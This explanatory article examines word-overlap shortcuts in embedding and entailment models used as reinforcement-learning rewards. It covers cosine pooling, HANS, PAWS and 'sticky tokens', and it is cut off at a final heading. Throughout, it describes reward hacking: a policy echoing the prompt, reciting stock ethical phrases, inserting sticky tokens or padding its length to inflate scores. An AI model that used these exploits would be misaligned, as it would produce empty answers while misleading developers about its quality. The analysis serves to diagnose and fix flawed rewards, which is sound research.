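# Word overlap with the prompt as a shortcut in embedding and entailment rewards

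## How similarity and entailment models are used as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes an answer to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For a math problem, a short rule can assign the reward by checking the final result. No such rule works for advice, summaries and explanations, so developers use human raters, large language models acting as judges, or, more cheaply, small ready-made models that compare one text with another.

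Some rewards come from embedding models, which measure how alike two texts are, and others come from entailment classifiers, which estimate whether one text follows from another. Both tend to give high scores to texts that share many words, even when the meanings differ. A policy can therefore earn reward without answering the question, by repeating the prompt's wording (a prompt echo) or reciting general ethical language that fits almost any prompt (stock moral phrasing).

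### The policy, the reward and one training step

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true objective, which is what developers want but nobody can compute, from the proxy reward, which the training code computes. Reward hacking occurs when training makes the policy more likely to give answers that score higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. An embedding model or entailment classifier that supplies the proxy is a scorer, and its weights stay frozen while the policy learns.

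Much recent work of this kind uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the 2024 DeepSeekMath project. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the scorer scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then makes the wording of above-average answers more likely and the wording of below-average answers less likely, with a cap on how much one step can change the policy. The average replaces a second network that older methods train to predict the reward, as *REX-RAG* (2025) explains. Groups are small. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers per prompt to train a model to write Tibetan. Because answers are compared only within their group, a poor answer still becomes more likely if the others score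 worse.

Most setups add a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the penalty charges the policy for departing from a reference model. Training then maximises the average of

R − β · KL

where R is the reward and β sets the price of drift. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the charge begins at zero and grows as the two diverge. The charge depends on distance alone. A change for the better costs as much as an equally large change for the worse.

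### What the scorers compute

A sentence embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a model assigns to a whole text. Training places texts with related meanings near one another. Zhang and colleagues prepared their scorer on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs: the training pulled translations together and pushed other sentences in the same batch apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

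cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Real texts seldom use the whole range. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions and found that cosine similarity between explanations was generally high. They subtracted each explanation's similarity to an average embedding and multiplied the remainder by four. Zhang and colleagues set the reward to zero below a threshold and rescaled values above it to run from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a cosine of 0.9 becomes a reward of 0.5. This kind of rescaling magnifies small differences in cosine, including any that come from shared words.

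Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. "Her business partner lied about the accounts" entails "Somebody lied", but not the reverse. The order of the two texts therefore matters, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both directions. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the logarithm of an NLI classifier's entailment probability as the reward for a finished summary. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, trained a model to simplify texts for language learners and ran an NLI classifier in both directions. A pair of passages earned 1 if each entailed the other, 0.5 if only one entailed the other, and 0 otherwise.

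### Why developers use them

Earlier rewards included ROUGE and BLEU, standard measures for summaries and translations that score an answer by the word sequences it shares with a reference answer that developers know or assume to be good. O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, instead used pretrained sentence-similarity models as rewards for image captions, and reported better results on measures of semantic similarity than training with BLEU.

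One reason similarity and entailment models caught on as rewards is that they are faster and cheaper to run than a large language model acting as judge. GRPO needs a score for every answer in every group, and a language-model judge makes each score slow and expensive. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a scorer with 150 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the general reward model they compared it with. Pappone and colleagues chose an encoder with 600 million parameters that turns a text into a vector in a single pass. They describe it as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than a language-model judge.

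These rewards are also dense, so nearly every answer gets an informative score. A rule that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else leaves a weak policy with almost nothing to learn from. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, compared such a rule with cosine similarity to a stronger model's output by training small GPT-2 models on five short tasks for 100,000 attempts each. The average reward stayed near zero under the exact-match rule. Under cosine similarity it rose on every task, reaching roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on producing antonyms. This supports the case for dense rewards, but it is weaker evidence that the answers became more correct, because the rising curves measure similarity and a wrong answer can still be similar to the stronger model's output. Plashchinsky also warns that generic or templated answers could score well.

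The third attraction is that these models can give credit for paraphrases. ROUGE gives a low score to a good answer that uses different words from the reference, and Pappone and colleagues object that keyword measures encourage a model to memorise the reference's key terms. Zhang and colleagues wanted their reward to treat paraphrases as equally valid. Before training, they checked on a small set of sentence pairs that their scorer gave higher values to pairs closer in meaning. This sensible check would miss a dependence on wording if the closer pairs also shared more words. Developers adopted these scorers largely to avoid counting shared words, so a scorer that still relies on them, because of how embedding models build their vectors, doesn't do what it was chosen to do.

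### Four ways to pair the texts

How much an echo can earn depends on which two texts the scorer receives.

| Texts compared | Typical use | Does repeating the prompt pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and reference answer | Explanations, question answering, translation | Only if the reference answer itself repeats the prompt |
| Answer and prompt or source text | Relevance to a question, rewriting | Directly |
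| Answer and a fixed statement of values | Moral or behavioural guidance | Only if the prompt happens to use the statement's words; reciting the statement pays on any prompt |
| Source text as premise, answer as hypothesis | Summaries, simplification | Directly |

When the scorer compares the answer with a reference answer, the policy cannot copy the reference because it doesn't see it. Repeating the prompt still earns some reward to the extent that the reference reuses the prompt's wording, as references often do. An answer to a question naturally repeats some of the question's nouns. Roit and colleagues note that the reference summaries in CNN/DM, a large collection of news articles, are mostly excerpts from the articles. In one of Plashchinsky's tasks, the correct answer was an exact copy of the prompt.

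In translation tasks, an embedding model that places translations close together should also place an untranslated source sentence close to its correct translation. Zhang and colleagues foresaw that mixed-language output might score well, and added a separate reward for staying in the right script. Other designs blend several measures of agreement with the reference. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, combines cosine similarity, two-way entailment and overlap in named entities. It gives a reward of +1 if the combined score is above a threshold and −1 otherwise, so an answer that barely clears the threshold gets the same reward as a perfect one.

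Comparing the answer with the prompt is appealing because it requires no reference answers. Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, trained a model on questions about regional and other discrimination and used the cosine similarity between question and answer to measure relevance. But a good answer doesn't mean the same thing as the question, and no answer can score higher on this measure than a copy of the question. Deng and Ji evidently saw the problem, because the same reward also penalizes sharing words with the prompt.

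In rewriting tasks, developers want the output to resemble the source, but an exact copy keeps the meaning perfectly and fails the task, so the reward must also encourage change. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) matches each output word to the source word with the closest embedding and averages the similarities; other parts of the reward have to encourage a change of style. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) rewards rewrites that are harder to translate and shapes its similarity term to avoid encouraging near-copies.

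Of these pairings, comparing the answer with a fixed statement of values has the least published work behind it. Work on moral rewards has more often used a classifier. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) rewarded text that a classifier labelled as conforming to social norms, and reduced text that broke them by 27 to 61 per cent. Such a classifier does not compare the answer with a particular sentence, whereas a similarity reward based on a value statement uses the same sentence for every prompt. Once the policy has found a phrase close to that statement, it can use the phrase to raise its reward on any prompt.

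When the source is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis, a high score for a copied sentence is correct, because a text entails each of its own sentences. But the reward omits everything else a reader wants from a summary. Roit and colleagues expected copying and tracked it with two measures. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the article, and density reflects how long the copied stretches are. In the simplification work of Jeong and colleagues, an unchanged text would get the full reward for preserving meaning but none for vocabulary, because the vocabulary reward measures improvement over the original. Jeong and colleagues also subtract a little for difficult words that the output keeps.

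An exact copy should score high on similarity and entailment, so when a reward favors copying, the fault is in the choice of texts to compare. A high score is a scoring error when the text reuses the words but changes or drops the meaning. Trained policies can exploit either problem, as well as flaws unrelated to copying. *Mending the Holes* (2026), for example, traces reward hacking in translation training to varied failures in the quality metric.

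### When the policy cannot write the compared text

The shortcut requires a policy that writes one of the texts being compared. Embedding rewards are also used for agents that act in games and simulated worlds. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, tested one that compares the embedding of the agent's observation with the embedding of a written goal or behaviour. An agent controlling a robot arm has to change the scene to raise that score and cannot do so by repeating the goal description. The embedding reward performed worst of the reward types they tried across four environments, but copying the goal text is not a plausible reason. The shortcut would become available in an environment that displays text the agent has typed, such as a web form.

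### A running example

A small case makes the comparisons concrete. It counts content words only, the words that carry the subject matter, and leaves out pronouns, articles and the like. It has three fixed texts:

- The prompt: "Should I tell my friend that her business partner lied?" (tell, friend, business, partner, lied)
- The reference answer: "Tell your friend what you know, and say how sure you are" (tell, friend, know, say, sure)
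- The value statement: "Be honest, fair and kind." (honest, fair, kind)

The policy might produce any of four candidate answers:

- An echo: "So, should you tell your friend that her business partner lied?" (tell, friend, business, partner, lied)
- A good answer close to the reference: "Tell her what you know and how sure you are" (tell, know, sure)
- A good answer in other words: "She deserves to hear it; explain your evidence first"
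- A stock phrase: "It is important to be honest, fair and kind to everyone."

The echo gives the user no advice, yet it contains every content word of the prompt. It shares only "tell" and "friend" with the reference answer, which repeats both from the prompt. The stock phrase contains all the content words of the value statement, and would do so whatever the user had asked. The good answer written in other words shares no content words with the prompt, the reference answer or the value statement, but a reward that measured meaning would rank it near the other good answer and well above the echo.

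## Why sentence embeddings give high scores for shared words

An embedding scorer gets from two texts to one number in four steps. A tokenizer cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. A transformer network then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and in every layer each token's vector takes in information from other tokens in the same text. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one. In average pooling, a text whose T tokens leave the network as the vectors h₁ to h_T gets the embedding

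(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Many embedding models built on large language models use the last token's vector, h_T, instead. The fourth step takes the cosine of the two embeddings.

Average pooling weights every token equally in the sentence embedding. Two texts made of the same words therefore start from the same word vectors, and only the network's layers can make their embeddings differ.

### The simplest case

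In a simplified model without the network, each distinct word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to every other word's vector. The dot product of two word vectors is then 1 if the words are identical and 0 otherwise. Text A has n distinct words, text B has m, and they share k. Their embeddings a and b are the averages of their word vectors.

Multiplying out a · b produces one term for each of the nm ways to pair a word from A with a word from B. Only the k matching pairs contribute, so a · b = k/(nm). The same reasoning gives a a squared length of n/n², or 1/n, so its length is 1/√n, and the length of b is 1/√m. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths leaves

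cos(a, b) = k / √(nm)

In this simplest case, cosine similarity is a count of shared words, adjusted for length. Applied to the content words of the running example (with "important" as a fourth content word in the stock phrase), it gives these scores:

| Answer | Against the prompt | Against the reference answer | Against the value statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Good answer close to the reference | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0 |
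| Good answer in other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock phrase | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Scoring responses by their similarity to the prompt ranks the response that echoes the prompt first. Scoring them by their similarity to the reference answer ranks the good answer worded like the reference first, but the echo still scores higher than the good answer that is worded differently.

Negation barely changes the score. If the echo becomes "So, should you not tell your friend that her business partner lied?" and "not" counts as a word, the score against the prompt is 5/√30, or 0.91. In general, a copy of an n-word text with one new word added scores √(n/(n+1)), which is 0.98 for 20 words and 0.995 for 100, so reversing the meaning of a longer text lowers the score less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports an example from a trained encoder called SONAR. Two long sentences about Fulbright grants,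 identical except that one has "may very well be" where the other has "may be", scored 0.96. When one of them was negated, the score was 0.98.

### What trained encoders change

In a trained encoder, the vectors for different words are no longer at right angles. The dot product of two averages is the average of the dot products for every pair of words, one from each text, so "explain" and "say" now add to the score, and the good answer that uses different words no longer scores 0. An identical pair still adds the most. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) measured this preference in embedding models for search, which gave higher scores when the query and document both used "US" than when one used "US" and the other "United States".

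Texts with different meanings can also have nearby vectors. Encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason encoders are insensitive to negation and antonyms.

The network's layers also make word order count. Singh and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* that averaging fixed word vectors gives every reordering of a sentence the same embedding, so "My friend lied to her partner" and "Her partner lied to my friend" would have a cosine of exactly 1. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured how well context separates different word orders by shuffling texts and comparing each with its original. For the language model T5 with average pooling, the cosine was 0.906 when blocks of eight words were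 shuffled and 0.729 when all the words were shuffled individually. For BERT, another widely used model, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. For T5's input vectors, taken before any layer had processed them, the cosine stayed near 0.90 however thoroughly the texts were shuffled.

Raw cosine scores are hard to compare across encoders, so whether 0.73 is high for a scrambled text depends on the encoder. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), randomly paired comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa, 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet.

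Deeper layers represent more than which words a sentence contains. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) gave two language models the same sentences and measured how well their internal representations agreed. Paraphrasing the sentences for one model lowered agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling them lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, agreement was higher for scrambled sentences than for paraphrases. However, two models could agree well with each other even if both give shared words too much weight.

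Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to recover each token's identity from its vector at different layers of a model. This was easiest in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again later. Yet the middle layers were also where texts with shared words most often ended up closer together than true paraphrases. Making the exact words harder to recover evidently isn't enough to remove their influence on similarity.

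Pooling is only part of the explanation. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, doesn't use it and instead compares texts token by token, like the style-transfer reward. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused a lot of an article's wording but did not summarise it. BERTScore scored them at least as high as the real summary in 64 per cent of cases. For BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text, the figure was 20 per cent.

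### Why training leaves the shortcut in place

Most sentence encoders learn by contrastive training, the method that Zhang and colleagues used for their Tibetan scorer. For a text a and a partner p of similar meaning, the usual loss is

−log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σₓ exp(cos(a, x)/τ) ]

where x runs over the partner and the other texts in the batch, which serve as wrong answers, and τ is a small constant that sharpens the differences. The loss shrinks as the partner pulls ahead of the rest.

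Counting words is often enough to achieve that. If a is the reference answer of the running example, p is the good answer close to it, and the wrong answer is an unrelated text about gardening, the simple formula gives a cosine with a of 0.77 for p and 0 for the gardening text. With τ at 0.05, the gardening text has about five million times less weight in the sum than p, so the loss is almost zero and there is almost nothing left to correct. Only a wrong answer that shares the words but changes the meaning would expose the shortcut, and random batches seldom contain one. Adding such examples on purpose is one of the main fixes.

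The shortcut works because texts about the same thing usually share vocabulary. But among texts on one subject, those that share more words can be further apart in meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, observes that people contradict an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing nearly all the words. In his material, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts together).

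*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether encoders could tell which of two statements was closer in opinion to a third, including when shared words no longer went with shared opinion. On statements by real participants, the encoder sentence-T5-XL was right 65.2 per cent of the time. In 875 rewritten cases, one statement kept the vocabulary but took the opposite stance, and the other kept the opinion in new words. Accuracy on these fell to 48.3 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, and every other encoder family in the test also failed. Rewards for advice or moral guidance need to distinguish a statement's opinion from its wording.

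Standard benchmarks can miss the problem for the same reason that training does. Singh and Agarwal measured the correlation between embedding distances and word overlap on STS-12, an established collection of sentence pairs for testing similarity. It was 0.66 to 0.68 for plain averages of word vectors, 0.61 for the small encoder MiniLM, 0.56 for a Qwen embedding model and 0.52 for a Sentence-BERT model. How much of this correlation is error can't be determined from these figures, because even perfect similarity scores would correlate with word overlap on ordinary pairs.

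### PAWS and the tests that followed

In 2019 Zhang, Baldridge and He released PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset designed to separate word overlap from meaning. The sentences in its non-paraphrase pairs share nearly all the same words, but in a different order that changes the meaning, as in the two sentences about the friend and the partner. Frias recounts that models failed on such pairs until developers trained them on similar ones.

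PAWS covers only half of the problem, because its true paraphrases also share most of their words. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) report in *Sentence Smith* that those paraphrases have an average word similarity of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for a set written by ChatGPT. They used both sets to build a harder test. Software turned one sentence of each pair into a graph of who does what to whom, made a single change to the graph, and turned the result back into a sentence. An encoder passed if it placed the original closer to its paraphrase than to the altered sentence.

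The 29 encoders did well when the paraphrase shared most of the original's words and much worse when it didn't. On a combined accuracy score, the best model, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 on the PAWS version to 0.80 on the ChatGPT version. LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, fell from 0.97 to 0.54. The altered sentence scored at least as high as the true paraphrase in 31 per cent of cases when the change was an antonym, 29 per cent when it was a negation, and 21 per cent when two participants swapped roles. The models' ranking correlated only moderately (0.54) with their ranking on MTEB, the benchmark developers usually consult when choosing an encoder.

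Frias varied meaning and word overlap independently. He made 80 pairs by matching each of 20 instructions or statements with four variants, which agreed or disagreed with the original in similar or different words. He then measured how often a pair from one group scored higher than a pair from another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Nine encoder set-ups scored high-overlap pairs above low-overlap pairs at rates of 0.975 to 1.000. With overlap held constant, they scored agreeing pairs above disagreeing pairs at rates of only 0.440 to 0.815.

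The strongest encoders were sensitive to meaning. When a reversal and a paraphrase had the same high overlap with the original, the two best set-ups scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling them apart. But overlap also shifted the scores a lot. The best cutoff between agreement and disagreement differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs, so no single cutoff works for both. With only ten pairs in each combination and one annotator, the figures for individual encoders are rough, but the difference between the effects of wording and meaning is large.

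Frias also tested the similarity evaluator in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for language-model applications. It accepts an answer if the cosine similarity between that answer and a reference answer is at least 0.8, so it works much like a reference-based reward. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of the wrong answers. In a separate check on a deployed system, a guard meant to detect changed instructions missed all 56 harmful edits. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", followed by the same condition, had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

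### Idioms and inserted words

The simple formula predicts that replacing two words matters less in a long sentence than in a short one. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) took English and Portuguese sentences containing noun compounds such as "eager beaver" and replaced the compound with a synonym ("hardworking person"), with literal synonyms of its parts ("restless rodent"), or with random words of similar frequency. Even the random replacements left sentence similarity high.

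Only the compound changed, so longer sentences kept a larger share of their words. English sentences from real texts averaged 23.4 words and kept over 91 per cent of them. He et al. therefore used sentence length as a stand-in for word overlap and correlated it with cosine similarity. For random replacements in English, the correlation was 0.87 with Word2Vec (which gives each word a fixed vector), 0.85 with a multilingual Sentence-BERT model, 0.80 with an OpenAI embedding model and 0.62 with LLaMA2.

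Some of this is legitimate, because a long sentence with one altered phrase keeps most of its content. But He and colleagues argue that a context-sensitive model should react when random words turn a sentence into nonsense, because those words should affect the vectors of all the others. The similarity between LLaMA2's vectors depended least on sentence length, so context seems to help. The Sentence-BERT model did hardly better than fixed word vectors, even though it was trained for sentence similarity.

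Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, made even smaller edits. They inserted either an article or the word "not" (or the Dutch equivalents) at random places in a sentence, so the harmless edit and the one that changed the meaning each added one word. For each encoder, they plotted how similar the edited sentences were to their originals, with one curve for the added articles and one for the negations. They call these Concept Separation Curves. The area shared by the two curves ranges from 0, when the encoder treats the two insertions quite differently, to 1, when it treats them alike.

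On 94 English survey questions, the curves' shared area was 0.98 for a Sentence-BERT model based on MPNet and 0.35 for LaBSE. For GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, it was 0.02 on short Dutch phrases about job skills, 0.29 on ordinary Dutch web text and 0.88 on the English questions. The curves generally overlapped more for longer sentences, as the formula predicts.

The 0.98 is weaker evidence for the word-overlap shortcut than it looks. Many of the MPNet model's scores were near −1, which a count of shared words would be unlikely to produce, and Keuren and colleagues suspect that the model reacts to any shift in the position of words. An MPNet encoder also came eighth of 29 in the *Sentence Smith* test. A small shared area doesn't prove that a model understands meaning, either. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, reached 0.45 on the survey questions, probably because "not"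 is rarer than "the".

### Length and sticky tokens

Some features of a text, such as its length, change its similarity score whatever the other text contains. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* cut 20,000 comments to various lengths and compared them with one another. Average similarity under BGE rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 words, although the comments and their topics stayed the same. Under mpnet it hardly changed. With an encoder like BGE, a policy might gain some reward simply by writing more.

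Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, searched 40 embedding models for "sticky tokens", which pull the similarity of almost any two texts towards one value when inserted repeatedly. That value is the average similarity between the model's own token vectors, about 0.8 in the base version of Sentence-T5. One of that model's sticky tokens is the Romanian word "lucrarea". Adding it several times to one of two unrelated sentences makes the model rate them as similar. It can also lower the score of a pair that started above 0.8, so in a reward it would raise the scores of bad answers and lower those of good ones.

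Chen and colleagues found 868 such tokens. About 7 per cent were control symbols, such as the marker for the end of a text, and many others were ordinary words or word fragments that a policy could write. In Sentence-T5, sticky tokens received an unusual amount of the network's attention, which may be how they outweigh the rest of the text. Inserting them into a medical search benchmark reduced Sentence-T5's score from 28.6 to 13.7, while inserting ordinary tokens barely changed it. The score of a larger encoder, UAE-Large, fell very little on the same benchmark. Sticky tokens don't have to appear in the prompt or the reference, so a check for copied wording would miss them.

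### Embedding models built on large language models

Newer embedding models, often built from language models with billions of parameters, handle rewording better. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) edited claims and tested whether encoders could still find the matching fact-checks. Two models built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral lost less accuracy than older ones based on BERT and T5. A reward that used such a model should score good answers more fairly when their wording differs from the prompt's.

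Recognising a false match is harder. Rizwan and colleagues tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, a 12-billion-parameter model, on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor with similar words but a different meaning. Both models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did poorly when it changed only a property or a relation, such as "open pizza boxes" versus "closed pizza boxes", or a motorcycle parked inside a building versus one parked outside. An answer that echoes the prompt or is subtly wrong usually keeps the same people and things, so it is closer to the cases these models still get wrong.

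Within a model family, larger encoders are better at distinguishing nearly identical sentences. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether encoders could identify which of two such English sentences matched a sentence in another language. Across more than 275 languages, Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.691 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.752 with 4 billion and 0.801 with 8 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. LaBSE, an older and much smaller model, scored 0.879. Accuracy was about 15 per cent lower for paragraphs that differed in only one sentence than for single sentences. This matters for rewards because policies often write several paragraphs.

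The foreign sentence in *ALEE* shares few words with the sentence it is compared with, so the test mainly measures whether an encoder detects a small change in meaning. Negation was the easiest change to detect there, but one of the hardest in *Sentence Smith*, where the negated sentence shared more words with the original than the paraphrase did. LaBSE shows the same contrast, scoring 0.879 in *ALEE* and 0.54 on the ChatGPT paraphrases. Its training on translations must explain part of the gap, but the pattern also fits Frias's finding that encoders can detect a reversal in meaning and still give it a high score because the words match.

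## Word overlap in entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads the premise and the hypothesis together, so it can check who did what to whom, whereas cosine similarity compares two vectors that the encoder computed separately. But classifiers trained on the standard NLI datasets also learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

### Correct and mistaken credit for copying

An entailment reward can give a high score to text that copies the premise's words, whether or not the premise entails that text. Suppose the premise is "The supplier was paid by her business partner." The premise entails a word-for-word copy of itself, so the copy is correctly rewarded even if it is useless as an answer. If the policy instead writes "The supplier paid her business partner", it reuses the premise's words but reverses who paid whom. A classifier that labels this "entailment" because the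 words match rewards it by mistake.

A better classifier gives less mistaken credit, but even a perfect one has to give a verbatim copy full marks, because any sentence entails itself. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) included pairs of identical sentences among the questions they asked human participants, and discarded the answers of anyone who got one wrong. Only a change to the reward itself, such as the vocabulary term that Jeong and colleagues used, can stop copying from being rewarded.

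### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI had picked up three rules of thumb that lead to mistaken credit, and they designed a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to expose it. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither of the two). The table gives each rule, a pair on which it fails, the numbers of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it, and the accuracy of a BERT classifier on HANS.

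| Rule | The premise entails... | Pair on which the rule fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy when the hypothesis follows / does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
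| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so each row's MNLI counts include those of the rows below. In MNLI the lexical overlap rule gives the right answer in 89 per cent of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle these by learning a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else, so the exceptions do less to correct it than one would expect from their number.

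McCoy and colleagues built the test from ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose words so that every noun was a plausible subject or object of the verbs, which prevents a classifier from rejecting a hypothesis merely because it sounds odd. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI.

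BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it labelled nearly everything "entailment", so it was almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and almost always wrong otherwise. It misclassified every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Used as a reward, such a classifier would have given high scores to almost any rearrangement of the premise.

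People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors seem to differ from the classifiers' errors. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent on HANS, with nearly equal accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tasks, and it got nearly every HANS pair right after they added similar pairs to its training set. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, likewise found that the overlap bias does not come from pre-training, when a model learns from general text before it sees any NLI pairs.

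### Results since HANS

BERT classifiers trained on MNLI still fail HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) measured an accuracy of 52 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. A classifier that always answered "entailment" would score 50 per cent, and theirs gave that label to 94.7 per cent of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT again in *UNMASK* and got 52.4 per cent.

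Newer models do much better on the test but still make many errors. RoBERTa, a BERT-sized model with more thorough pre-training, reached 74.5 per cent in the same work by Ravuru and Srivastava. If it got nearly all the entailed pairs right, as BERT did, it was wrong on about half of the others. A classifier based on DeBERTa-large, a later encoder, scored 79.1 per cent in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025). GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024, scored 82 per cent when Min and colleagues prompted it without examples, compared with 91 per cent on MNLI.

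A higher HANS score doesn't always mean better comprehension. When Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87 per cent but its MNLI score fell to 75. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, and GPT-4o rejected more hypotheses of every kind, including true ones. A developer who chose a scorer by its HANS score alone might pick one that gives too little reward to correct answers.

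MNLI accuracy is also a poor guide to performance on HANS. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT classifiers with similar MNLI scores varied widely on HANS. Size alone doesn't help much if the model is trained on little NLI data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 32 examples from SNLI, an older NLI dataset whose premises are photo captions. They scored between 50 and 57 per cent on HANS. Several of these models also did poorly on SNLI itself, so their failure may have had little to do with word overlap. A 13-billion-parameter OPT model provides stronger evidence of the shortcut, because it scored 83 per cent on SNLI but only 57 on HANS.

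These scores show that classifiers make the errors that an overlap rule would produce. Ravuru and Srivastava tested more directly whether overlap causes these errors. They had a language model rewrite NLI pairs to remove a suspected cue without changing the correct label. A second model checked the rewrites, and the classifier scored both versions. If removing a cue lowered the probability of the label associated with it, the classifier had been using that cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six, including three versions of word overlap for both models. The edits often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect of each cue is an upper limit. In a manual check of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 kept the correct label.

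Word overlap is still a cue in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of a rule that guesses labels from overlap alone, choosing "entailment" for the sentence pairs with the most overlap, "contradiction" for the middle group and "neutral" for those with the least. The rule's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 57 per cent before filtering and 40 per cent on a hard subset selected partly to even out the overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. Sentence length also varied with overlap, so it may explain some of the decline.

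Every hypothesis in HANS reuses the premise's words, so HANS can't reveal the opposite error. Rajaee and colleagues looked at pairs with little overlap and found a strong bias towards "not entailed". A policy may therefore get too little reward for putting a true statement in its own words and too much for scrambling the premise. In the running example, this bias would lower the score of the good answer that shares no words with the other texts, even with a premise that supports it.

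### When the hypothesis alone gives away the label

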